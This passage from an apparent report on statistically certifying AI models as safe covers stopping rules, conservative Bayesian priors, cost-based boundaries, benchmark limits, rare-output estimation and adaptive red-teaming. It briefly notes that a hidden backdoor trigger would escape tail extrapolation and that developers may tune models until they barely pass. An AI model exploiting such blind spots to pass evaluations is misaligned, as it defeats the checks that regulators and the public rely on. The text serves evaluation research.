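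The judge is more useful for common failures. Feng and colleagues' main comparison uses a tolerated rate of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. They also derive how accurate the judge must be for their method to outperform the human labels alone. An evaluator concerned with rare harms would do better to have people review every answer the judge flags, because most of the uncertainty in the example comes from harmless answers that the judge flags by mistake.

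## Stopping rules based on prior probabilities and costs

A 5% limit on false certification means that an unsafe system has at most a 5% chance of being certified. The probability that a certified system is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before testing, so it need not be 95%. A Bayesian evaluator accounts for this by starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible harm rates, and updating it after each result to get a *posterior*. She certifies the system once the posterior gives a high enough probability that the harm rate is below the tolerated rate, and can declare it unsafe once that probability is low enough.

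### Starting with a uniform prior

The simplest prior is uniform, with every harm rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the posterior probability that the harm rate is above p0 is (1 − p0)^(n+1). For a tolerated rate of 1% and a required probability of 95%, she needs

0.99^(n+1) ≤ 0.05,

so n + 1 is 299 and she can certify after 298 clean trials. That is one fewer than the fixed test with "unsafe" as its null. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, prove that the difference is always exactly one trial, however many failures the record contains.

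Their paper came out of discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 1,000, which requires 4,602 demands without a failure under a uniform prior. If the software fails during the test, engineers have to find and repair the fault. The regulator proposed to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This rule is less strict than it looks, because it ignores the failure as well as the successful demands before it. Software that is repaired and retested enough times will eventually pass, however unreliable it is.

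Littlewood and Wright keep the whole record instead. With one failure, the posterior reaches 99% after 6,635 demands in total, so the length of the second test depends on when the failure happened:

| First failure on demand | Further clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Software that fails on the last demand thus gets an easier second test. Littlewood and Wright thought a failure should always count against the system, and found that it does if the requirement concerns future performance. A 99% probability of no failures in the next 46 demands also initially takes 4,602 demands without failure. One failure raises the total to 9,229, so a failure on the last demand leaves 4,627 more, slightly more than the original test required. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2).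 The first failure doubles this rate, and bringing it back down takes about twice as many demands in total.

These rules do not assume that the repair improved the system, but they also do not account for the possibility that it introduced a worse fault, as Littlewood and Wright admit. This omission matters more for AI models. Llama 3 became more toxic when Richter and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks, so retraining a model to remove one harmful behaviour could well add another.

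### Assuming only what the evaluator can defend

A uniform prior over a system's harm rate is a strong assumption, even though it looks like ignorance. It assigns only a 1% probability to a harm rate below 1%, and a 50% probability to a harm rate above 50%. Although that sounds pessimistic, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a uniform prior can produce optimistic conclusions when the evaluator also thinks the system may have no faults.

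Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% probability to a harm rate of exactly zero, spreads the other 90% uniformly over all possible rates, and calls the system safe if its rate is below 1%. She then reaches 95% confidence that it is safe after only 75 clean trials. She needs so few because most of the 90% was on high harm rates, which a few clean trials rule out, and very little was on rates just above 1%, which take many more.

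*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the evaluator only for beliefs she can defend, such as a probability θ that the system is very safe, rather than a full prior distribution. Of the many priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) relates the approach to the wider literature on robust Bayesian inference.

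If "very safe" means a harm rate of zero, the worst prior puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, at the tolerated rate itself. That rate counts as unsafe, and no other unsafe rate is as likely to produce a clean record. After n clean trials, the probability that the system is safe is therefore at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n).

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p0)^n must be no more than θ / (19(1 − θ)). When θ is 0.5 and p0 is 1%, that means 0.99^n ≤ 1/19, which takes 293 trials. When θ is 0.1, it means 0.99^n ≤ 1/171, which takes 512:

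| Prior probability of a zero harm rate (θ) | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system with a 1% harm rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 293 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 512 | 0.6% |

An evaluator who is 10% sure that a system is perfect and adds a uniform prior needs no more trials than a conservative evaluator who is 90% sure. The uniform prior, which she may have chosen only for convenience, reduces the number of trials she needs by 437.

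The worst-case prior for one question can be optimistic for another, so evaluators have to redo the calculation for each claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.05%, and ask how likely the next demand is to fail. Before any testing, the worst case is about 1.05%, because the expert's beliefs allow a 1% chance that the system always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case is 0.057%.

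After a single harmful outcome, the probability that the harm rate is zero falls to 0, and so does confidence in the claim that the system is safe. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result by pointing out that when a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, people normally withdraw it and look for the fault, whatever its earlier record.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to self-driving cars, which do have accidents. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

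A fatality greatly increases the number of test miles this method requires. To support a limit of 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles after one fatality, an assessor who started out 90% confident that the car is safe needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a fatality rate below one in 10^15 miles, and the worst-case prior places the 90% probability at that minimum. A fatality would be almost impossible at that rate, so observing one is strong evidence against the belief that the car is safe.

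They also consider software updates. If the old version has driven the required 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative bounds for software that can produce both false negatives and false positives, including cases where the assessor is unsure which type of failure occurred.

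### The dispute over optional stopping

*Optional stopping* means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more. For a given set of results, a Bayesian evaluator's posterior is the same whether she looks once or after every trial. Parmigiani (2012) explains why in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*. The decision to stop depends only on the results, so it multiplies their probability by the same factor at every harm rate, and that factor cancels out of the posterior.

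With a uniform prior and a tolerated rate of 1%, she certifies after 298 trials with no harm, 472 with one harmful outcome, 627 with two, and so on. This is almost exactly the unplanned extension that raised the false certification rate of a fixed test from 5% to 7.6%. For a system with a harm rate of exactly 1%, the errors accumulate:

| Trials | Harmful outcomes allowed | Probability that the system has passed by then |
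|---|---|---|
| 298 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 472 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 627 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 772 | 3 | 10.8% |

With no limit on the number of trials, the probability that she certifies reaches 100%. In a long test, she certifies whenever the number of harmful outcomes is about 1.6 standard deviations below what a 1% rate would produce. The count will eventually fall that low by chance, although this may take an enormous number of trials.

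Bayesians reply that an evaluator tests a system whose rate is unknown, not one she knows to have a rate of exactly 1%, and wants to know how often a posterior of 95% turns out to be right. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes a simulation in which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested this. He generated 40,000 experiments, half with no effect and half with an effect drawn from the prior. Each stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The final odds were accurate. For example, among experiments that ended at about 10 to 1 for an effect, roughly ten had a real effect for every one that did not.

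*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this calibration as a theorem that holds for any stopping rule, as long as the prior does not depend on the rule. If the systems under test come from the evaluator's prior, at most 5% of those she certifies at 95% are unsafe, however often she checks the results. She is certain to go wrong when the rate is exactly 1%, but a uniform prior gives that rate zero probability, so it does not affect the average. Bayesians can also ask why two evaluators with identical records of one harmful outcome in 472 trials should reach different verdicts just because one had planned to stop earlier.

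Critics answer that the average is only as reliable as the prior. De Heide and Grünwald, who otherwise favour Bayesian tests over p-values, point out that most users choose a default prior for convenience and would not bet on it. They want to know what happens at a fixed true rate, where calibration can fail. Under a uniform prior, 99% of systems have a harm rate above 1%. But developers may keep adjusting a model until it seems just good enough to pass, so submitted models could cluster around the limit. If every one had a harm rate of exactly 1%, every certificate would be wrong despite its posterior probability of 95%.

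For release decisions, the critics have the stronger case, because the developer chooses which model to submit and often when to stop testing. But a Bayesian rule can satisfy them with a suitable prior. With θ at 0.5, the conservative evaluator certifies when the record is 19 times as probable at a harm rate of zero as at 1%. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe system then passes at most 1 time in 19, or 5.3%, however often she checks the results. With θ at 0.9, nearly half of all systems with a 1% harm rate would pass, which is acceptable only if such systems really are rare.

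Evaluators can report both kinds of result. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance for drug developers, covers how to choose success criteria and how to evaluate a trial's *operating characteristics*, such as how often the design would approve a drug that does not work.

### Deriving the boundaries from costs

Neither side of this dispute explains why the evaluator should require 95% instead of 90% or 99.9%. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treats testing as a decision problem that weighs the losses from wrong verdicts against the cost of collecting data. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) had already derived the best stopping rules for such problems in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. The best rule minimizes the expected total cost, so the prior, the losses and the cost of a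 trial determine its stopping boundaries.

Suppose a system either never causes harm or causes it in 1% of trials, and the evaluator considers these two possibilities equally likely. One harmful outcome proves that the system is unsafe, so she only has to decide how many harmless trials are enough. She expresses every loss as a multiple of the price of one trial.

Let π be her current probability that the system is unsafe and L the loss from a false certification. One more trial costs 1. It exposes an unsafe system with probability π × 0.01, which saves her L. She should therefore continue as long as

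π × 0.01 × L > 1,

and certify when π falls to 100/L. Each clean trial lowers π, so once a further trial is not worth its price, no later one will be either.

| Loss from a false certification, in trials | Certify when the probability of "unsafe" is at most | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 293 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 458 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 688 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 917 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the loss adds only about 229 trials, because the evidence from clean trials multiplies.

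The first row shows that an evaluator who stops at the usual 95% standard acts as if a false certification cost only as much as 2,000 trials. At $10 per trial, that is $20,000, which may be reasonable for a chatbot that is occasionally rude but not for one that could help somebody make a weapon.

The loss from a false alarm, meaning the rejection of a safe system, determines when to reject. Suppose this loss equals the cost of 2,000 trials, and the loss from a false certification equals the cost of 10,000. An evaluator who is more than about 92% sure from the start that the system is unsafe should reject it immediately, because testing would cost more than it is worth. If the loss from a false alarm equals the cost of only about 660 trials, she should reject immediately whenever she is more than 50% sure that the system is unsafe.

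If even the safer kind of system caused harm in 0.5% of trials, a harmful outcome would raise π without settling which kind of system was being tested. The evaluator would then continue until π fell to a lower boundary, where she would certify, or rose to an upper one, where she would reject. This is an SPRT whose boundaries come from costs instead of chosen error rates. Blackwell and colleagues give explicit solutions for problems with two possible verdicts and a constant cost per observation.

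### Priors and losses for an AI model

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for a prior probability that software has no faults: the record of earlier products from the same organisation and process, and evidence that its checks catch nearly all faults. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also draw on the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

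There is only weak evidence for setting a prior probability that a large language model is safe. A developer has released only a few earlier models, each different from the last, and no existing check can establish that a model will never produce a harmful reply. Bishop and colleagues think an expert can reasonably believe that a very simple, formally verified system is perfect, but would find it hard to say how probable it is that a complex system has an extremely low failure rate.

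A simple safeguard around the model could justify a stronger prior. Zhao and colleagues make this argument for cars with a separate safety system that can stop the vehicle without using machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a fixed program that blocks any payment above a certain amount. That would support a high θ when the safety claim is about large unauthorised payments, but not when it is about harmful advice.

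The losses are just as hard to agree on, partly because different people bear them. The developer pays for the trials and loses revenue during a delay, while much of the harm from a false certification falls on the public. In the example above, suppose the developer is 90% sure that the model is harmless and puts the loss from a false certification at 2,000 trials. The regulator is only 10% sure and puts the loss at 100,000. The developer would certify after 75 clean trials and the regulator after 906. If the developer accepted the regulator's figure for the loss but kept its own prior, it would need 469 clean trials.

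More data can bring the developer's and the regulator's beliefs together. Parmigiani cites a theorem, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, that two people's predictions eventually become and stay close if they agree on which events are possible. After 906 clean trials, both the developer and the regulator would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.1% or less. But an evaluator who gives zero probability to "safe" will never certify the model, however many clean trials it completes. Testing also can't settle how much weight to give to an injury.

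If the parties cannot agree on a prior, they can use what Wald calls a *minimax* solution, which minimises the expected loss in the worst case. If the loss is 10,000 trials for a false certification and at least 500 for a false alarm, the minimax plan in the example certifies after 362 clean trials. An evaluator who considers the two kinds of system equally likely would need 458. The minimax plan needs fewer because it also takes into account the loss from testing a harmless system for too long. The parties would still have to agree on the losses before testing, since a developer who could choose them afterwards could justify stopping at almost any point in a clean record.

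## Which safety claims finite testing can establish

A developer who calls a model safe may mean that it never causes a certain harm, that it causes the harm less often than some limit, or that the harm it causes is small on average. Testing cannot establish some claims, however many trials an evaluator runs. For the claims it can establish, error limits, priors and costs determine how many trials the evaluator needs.

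### "It never happens"

One confirmed harmful reply refutes the claim that a model never gives one, but clean trials cannot verify the claim, because a system with a very low harm rate can produce the same record. Suppose an evaluator certifies "never" after a million clean trials. A system that causes harm once in 100 million uses passes 99% of the time, and one that causes harm once in 10 billion uses passes 99.99% of the time. To limit false certification to 5% for every harm rate above zero, the evaluator must also refuse to certify perfect systems at least 95% of the time.

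A prior helps establish that a system never causes harm only if it excludes very low nonzero harm rates. If an evaluator gives a 50% probability to a harm rate of zero and 50% to a rate of one in a million, 300 clean trials raise the probability of zero from 50% to only 50.01%. The conservative Bayesian evaluator described earlier reached 95% after 293 clean trials, but for the weaker claim that the harm rate is below 1%.

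### "It does little harm on average"

A claim about average harm seems more modest, and it has the advantage of counting a disaster as worse than an insult. But a very rare disaster can account for most of that average without occurring in the test.

Suppose an evaluator measures harm in dollars, tolerates an average of $1 per use, and has a test of a million trials that certifies a harmless system 80% of the time. If that system instead had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $100 billion of damage at each use, its average harm would be $100 per use. But 99.9% of the time the disaster would not occur in a million trials, so the test would still certify the system at least 79.9% of the time. Making the disaster rarer and proportionally larger brings this minimum as close to 80% as desired while the average harm stays at $100. A test that limits false certification to 5% for every such system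 must therefore certify the harmless one at most 5% of the time.

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1956. If the possible distributions include ones with arbitrarily extreme values, no test of the average has more power than its significance level. Their result covers quantities that can be extreme in both directions, such as profits and losses. Harm cannot be less than zero, so an evaluator can still detect a system whose average harm is too high, but she cannot certify one whose average is low enough.

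An evaluator can certify a limit on the average harm per use if the harm from any one reply has a known maximum. If no reply can do more than $1 million of damage, an average of $1 or more requires a harmful reply at least once in a million uses, and about 3 million clean trials rule that out. The test can't establish the maximum, though, and nobody has a convincing figure for the most serious misuse of AI. Evaluators can avoid the problem by setting a separate tolerated rate for each level of harm.

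### What makes a claim verifiable

In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) call a claim verifiable if, for any error limit, some method endorses the claim with a probability no higher than that limit when it is false, and with a probability approaching 100% as the sample grows when it is true. A claim is refutable if its negation is verifiable.

Genin and Kelly prove that, for independent trials and under mild technical conditions, a claim is verifiable only if it corresponds to an *open set*. This means that whenever the claim is true of a system, it is also true of every system that gives sufficiently close probabilities to everything the evaluator could observe. The claim "the harm rate is below 1%" meets this condition. If the true rate is 0.8%, for example, nearby rates such as 0.79% and 0.81% are also below 1%. "The harm rate is zero" does not meet it,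 because positive rates can be arbitrarily close to zero. Genin and Kelly give the example of the claim that a coin's bias is exactly one half, which tosses can refute but never verify.

| Claim | Can testing verify it? | Can testing refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm never occurs | No | Yes |
| The harm rate is below 1% | Yes | Yes, unless the rate is exactly 1% |
| Average harm is below a limit, with no maximum harm | No | Yes, unless the average is exactly at the limit |

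The exception in the second row explains why the paired tests described earlier usually run forever at a rate of exactly 1%.

Calling a claim "verifiable" means that testing will eventually give an answer, but not by any particular time. In 1958 Wassily Hoeffding and Jacob Wolfowitz studied when a test can separate two sets of hypotheses with both error probabilities as small as desired. A fixed number of trials can separate harm rates up to 0.5% from rates of 1% or more, because there is a gap between them. It cannot separate all rates below 1% from all rates above it, because some rates on either side are too close for that number of trials to distinguish. A sequential test can, because it runs longer when the rate is closer to the limit. The gambler who knows the true rate needs about 14,000 trials on average when it is 0.8%, and about 5.9 million when it is 0.99%. An evaluator who does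 not know the rate cannot know beforehand how many trials she will need.

Amir Dembo and Yuval Peres examined a weaker standard in 1994, and Genin and Kelly prove a similar result for it. The evaluator may change her verdict as often as she likes, provided she eventually settles on the right one. Even the claim that a system never gives a harmful reply meets this standard. The evaluator asserts it until the first harmful reply and then withdraws it, so she is right in the long run either way. But this is no use to a regulator who has to decide on a particular day, because the evaluator can't put a limit on the probability that her current verdict is wrong.

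### The price of rarity

That leaves a limit on the harm rate as the claim that testing can certify. The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence, and converts each tolerated rate into the average number of harms that it permits in a billion uses:

| Tolerated rate | Clean trials needed | Harms permitted in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
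| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 1,000 |

At $10 per trial, the trials in the last row would cost about $30 million. Getting the permitted number of failures below one would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. That is three times the number of uses the trials are meant to protect, so testing on that scale would itself be a deployment.

Public benchmarks belong near the top of the table. Kaur reviewed eight of them, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have enough prompts to certify a harm rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, but none has enough for 1 in 1,000. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, that rules out harm rates above about 1 in 174 at the same confidence. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get this result 59% of the time.

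Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft. A common target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish such low rates.

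Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several less reliable components doesn't avoid the need for extensive testing, because verifying to the required precision that the components fail independently would take as much testing as the combination was supposed to save. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 1 request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses 1 dangerous reply in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous reply reaches the user on only 1 request in a million, and a few thousand tests of each component would seem to be enough. But the same requests may cause both to fail. If the filter misses a tenth of the dangerous replies that this chatbot actually gives, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000.

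In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning. If an evaluator starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. Likewise, under the uniform prior, a chatbot that has given a million clean replies has about a 50% chance of giving another million without a failure, and about a 0.1% chance of giving another billion. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a system may well be very reliable, but the evidence for it has to come from its design and development as well as from testing.

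Safety claims about cars are easier to test because human drivers set a less demanding standard. The earlier figure of 275 million miles without a fatality comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If a car's fatality rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a developer would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing that the car is safer.

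Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even with no fatalities, that distance could rule out only fatality rates above about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate of 1.09, so it is too short to show that the cars match human drivers on deaths. Human drivers cause about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car does no worse on injuries, and a fleet with 127 million miles could show this even with many injuries.

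### The evidential ceiling

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, turns this observation into a rule for planning evaluations. The *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk", given a fixed testing budget. For a benchmark, the result that argues most strongly for safety is a clean record. If the elevated harm rate is p and the acceptable one is r × p, a clean record of n independent trials is

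[(1 − r × p) / (1 − p)]^n

times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the elevated one. Relabelling or aggregating the same results cannot raise this factor.

Kaur then asks which harm rates a given budget can handle. Let N be the largest affordable number of independent trials, and F the factor by which the evaluator wants to shift the odds. The boundary lies at a harm rate of approximately

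ln(F) / (N × (1 − r)).

Kaur's two theorems state that a clean record within the budget can shift the odds by a factor of F if the elevated rate is above the boundary, but not if it is below. With 100,000 trials, a factor of 2 and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

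The preprint acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. "Impossible" means impossible within the chosen budget, so a laboratory that could run and reliably score 10 million trials would move the boundary to about 1 in 7 million. A factor of 2 is very weak evidence, since it takes an evaluator from even odds to only 67% confidence. With a factor of 20, the boundary for 100,000 trials rises to about 1 in 17,000.

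Kaur notes that counting borderline replies as harmful can lift a category of harm above the boundary. But the evaluator then certifies the rate of replies that are borderline or worse. An evaluator who shows that this rate is below 1 in 1,000 has shown only that the rate of catastrophic replies is also below 1 in 1,000, and that limit may be far too high.

The preprint's most surprising claim is that a clean benchmark record can be stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. Kaur compares the two on 520 prompts, measuring the strength of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the elevated rate of harmful replies is 1%, the clean record is 1.4 times as strong as a single harmful reply. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the harmful reply is 1.7 times as strong as the clean record. The two are equal at about 0.13%.

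Both comparisons assume that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The table varies that assumption, and shows which hypothesis each result favours and by what factor:

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | No harm in 520 prompts | One harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | acceptable, 13.7 | acceptable, 6.8 |
| 1% | 0.1% | acceptable, 111 | acceptable, 11 |
| 1% | 0.001% | acceptable, 185 | elevated, 5.5 |
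| 0.1% | 0.05% | acceptable, 1.3 | elevated, 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | acceptable, 1.6 | elevated, 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | acceptable, 1.7 | elevated, 595 |

Both results in the first row are evidence of safety, so the clean record does not outweigh a failure in the ordinary sense. At an elevated rate of 1%, a single failure is evidence against safety only if the acceptable rate is below about 1 in 18,000.

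Kaur's ordering holds under most changes to the halving assumption. At 1%, the clean record remains the stronger result unless the acceptable rate is below about 1 in 3 million. At 0.1%, the failure is stronger in every row, but how much stronger depends almost entirely on the assumption. One harmful reply is very weak evidence with halving but close to decisive against an acceptable rate of one in a million. Halving is a natural choice for a developer who wants to show that a new model is twice as safe as the last one, but it greatly understates how alarming a failure is when the harm should practically never happen.

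Kaur separately treats the question of whether a model *can* produce a harmful output. A reproduced failure nearly settles that question, but if the output is rare, a clean record of any feasible length provides almost no evidence about it. The same limit applies to the claim that a model never produces the output, since one failure refutes that claim but no clean record can verify it.

### Estimating harms that are too rare to observe

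Some researchers reply that evaluators need not wait for rare harms to appear. With *importance sampling*, an evaluator tests cases that are likely to produce harm more often than they occur in real use, and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. If 1 in 10,000 real requests is about explosives, she can fill half her test with such requests and count each harmful reply to them as 1/5,000 of a harm.

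*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this to benchmarks on which models almost never fail. The method learns which inputs tend to cause errors and samples them more heavily. It estimates error rates of roughly 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. At the lower rate, random sampling would need about 100 million trials for the same precision. However, an error rate of 0.01% is only four nines of reliability, and five nines would require a rate ten times lower.

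A model's replies also vary from one attempt to the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave only its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. A benchmark that asks each question once can therefore miss many harmful replies that a persistent user would find.

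To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. They sample from this version and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. However, this comparison cannot test the method on much rarer replies. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 ordinary samples contains it. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

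Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. So that they could measure the true probabilities, they used very small models (one to four layers), random strings of tokens as inputs, and a single output token as the event. They took about 4.3 billion samples per model and input distribution for this measurement, and gave each estimation method a budget equivalent to 65,536 model runs.

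Importance sampling did best. The main alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It does not need to find an input that triggers the rare output. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because searching for triggering inputs is sometimes hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding an input for a chosen output is infeasible although the output's probability is easy to work out.

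Many of the raw estimates in this experiment were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an evaluator would not have those probabilities, since they are what she is trying to estimate. They introduce a score that can handle estimates of zero, and a method that estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. On small models, their method was often the most accurate when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation could do better, because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be welcome in a release decision, but an evaluator cannot treat it as a guarantee.

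Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a similar step-by-step approach that needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply, the method finds the prompts with the longest replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as long, and repeats. If each step keeps the top tenth, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method requires a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to the harmful behavior. Reply length rises gradually, but if a model flatly refuses every request for a nerve agent until one succeeds, the refusals all score the same and give no basis for choosing which prompts to vary.

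The estimates also apply to prompts that the method assembles from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. They vary substantially with the choice of that other model, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates do not measure how common the behaviour is in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does predict rates in real use, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. But Eshra and colleagues point out that this kind of direct simulation loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

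### Extending the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompts in a larger deployment. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, which may be well above zero even if the output never appears. They then take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that they should lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend the line.

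The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They also assume that the ten highest values already show how the tail behaves, and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

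The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts in deployment. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method. They were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment, 86% were within a factor of 10. These forecasts can help a developer decide where to look for trouble, but a regulator with a firm limit would find a one-in-three chance of an underestimate hard to accept.

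The largest deployment in these experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but the data are not enough to confirm that the line stays straight. It could bend if the worst prompts work differently from the merely bad ones. A backdoor of the kind described earlier would have this effect, because the riskiest prompts without the trigger provide no evidence about those that contain it.

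Importance sampling makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it depends on the search having found the important cases. Its estimates can be correct on average and still be too low nearly every time. Suppose a model causes harm in 1 of 10,000 uses, always in one obscure language, and the evaluator's search has overlooked that language, so each of her samples has only a one-in-a-million chance of using it. With 10,000 samples, she has a 99% chance of seeing no harm and estimating a rate of zero. In the other 1% of cases, her estimate is about 100 times too high, which makes the average correct.

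A high estimate of a system's failure rate is better evidence of danger than a low estimate is of safety. If an estimate is never negative and is correct on average, it can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. An evaluator who declares a system unsafe only when the estimate exceeds 20 times the tolerated rate will therefore wrongly reject a safe system at most 5% of the time. No comparable limit applies to estimates that are far too low, so a low estimate cannot certify that a system is safe.

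A tester who searches for harmful behavior can restore the statistical guarantee by drawing at least half of her samples at random from ordinary use. A system that causes harm at least once in a million uses then has at least a one-in-2-million chance of doing so in each trial. She can certify the system after about 6 million clean trials, twice as many as she would need without searching. If she could show that her search makes any such harm at least 1,000 times as frequent, about 3,000 clean trials would be enough, but the clean trials cannot show that.

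## Audits that choose their test cases as they go

In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and they look at each reply before deciding what to try next. This finds failures quickly, but it breaks the assumption behind nearly all the calculations so far, that trials are random draws from one fixed collection of requests. Most testers who search for harmful behaviour do not reserve half their budget for random samples.

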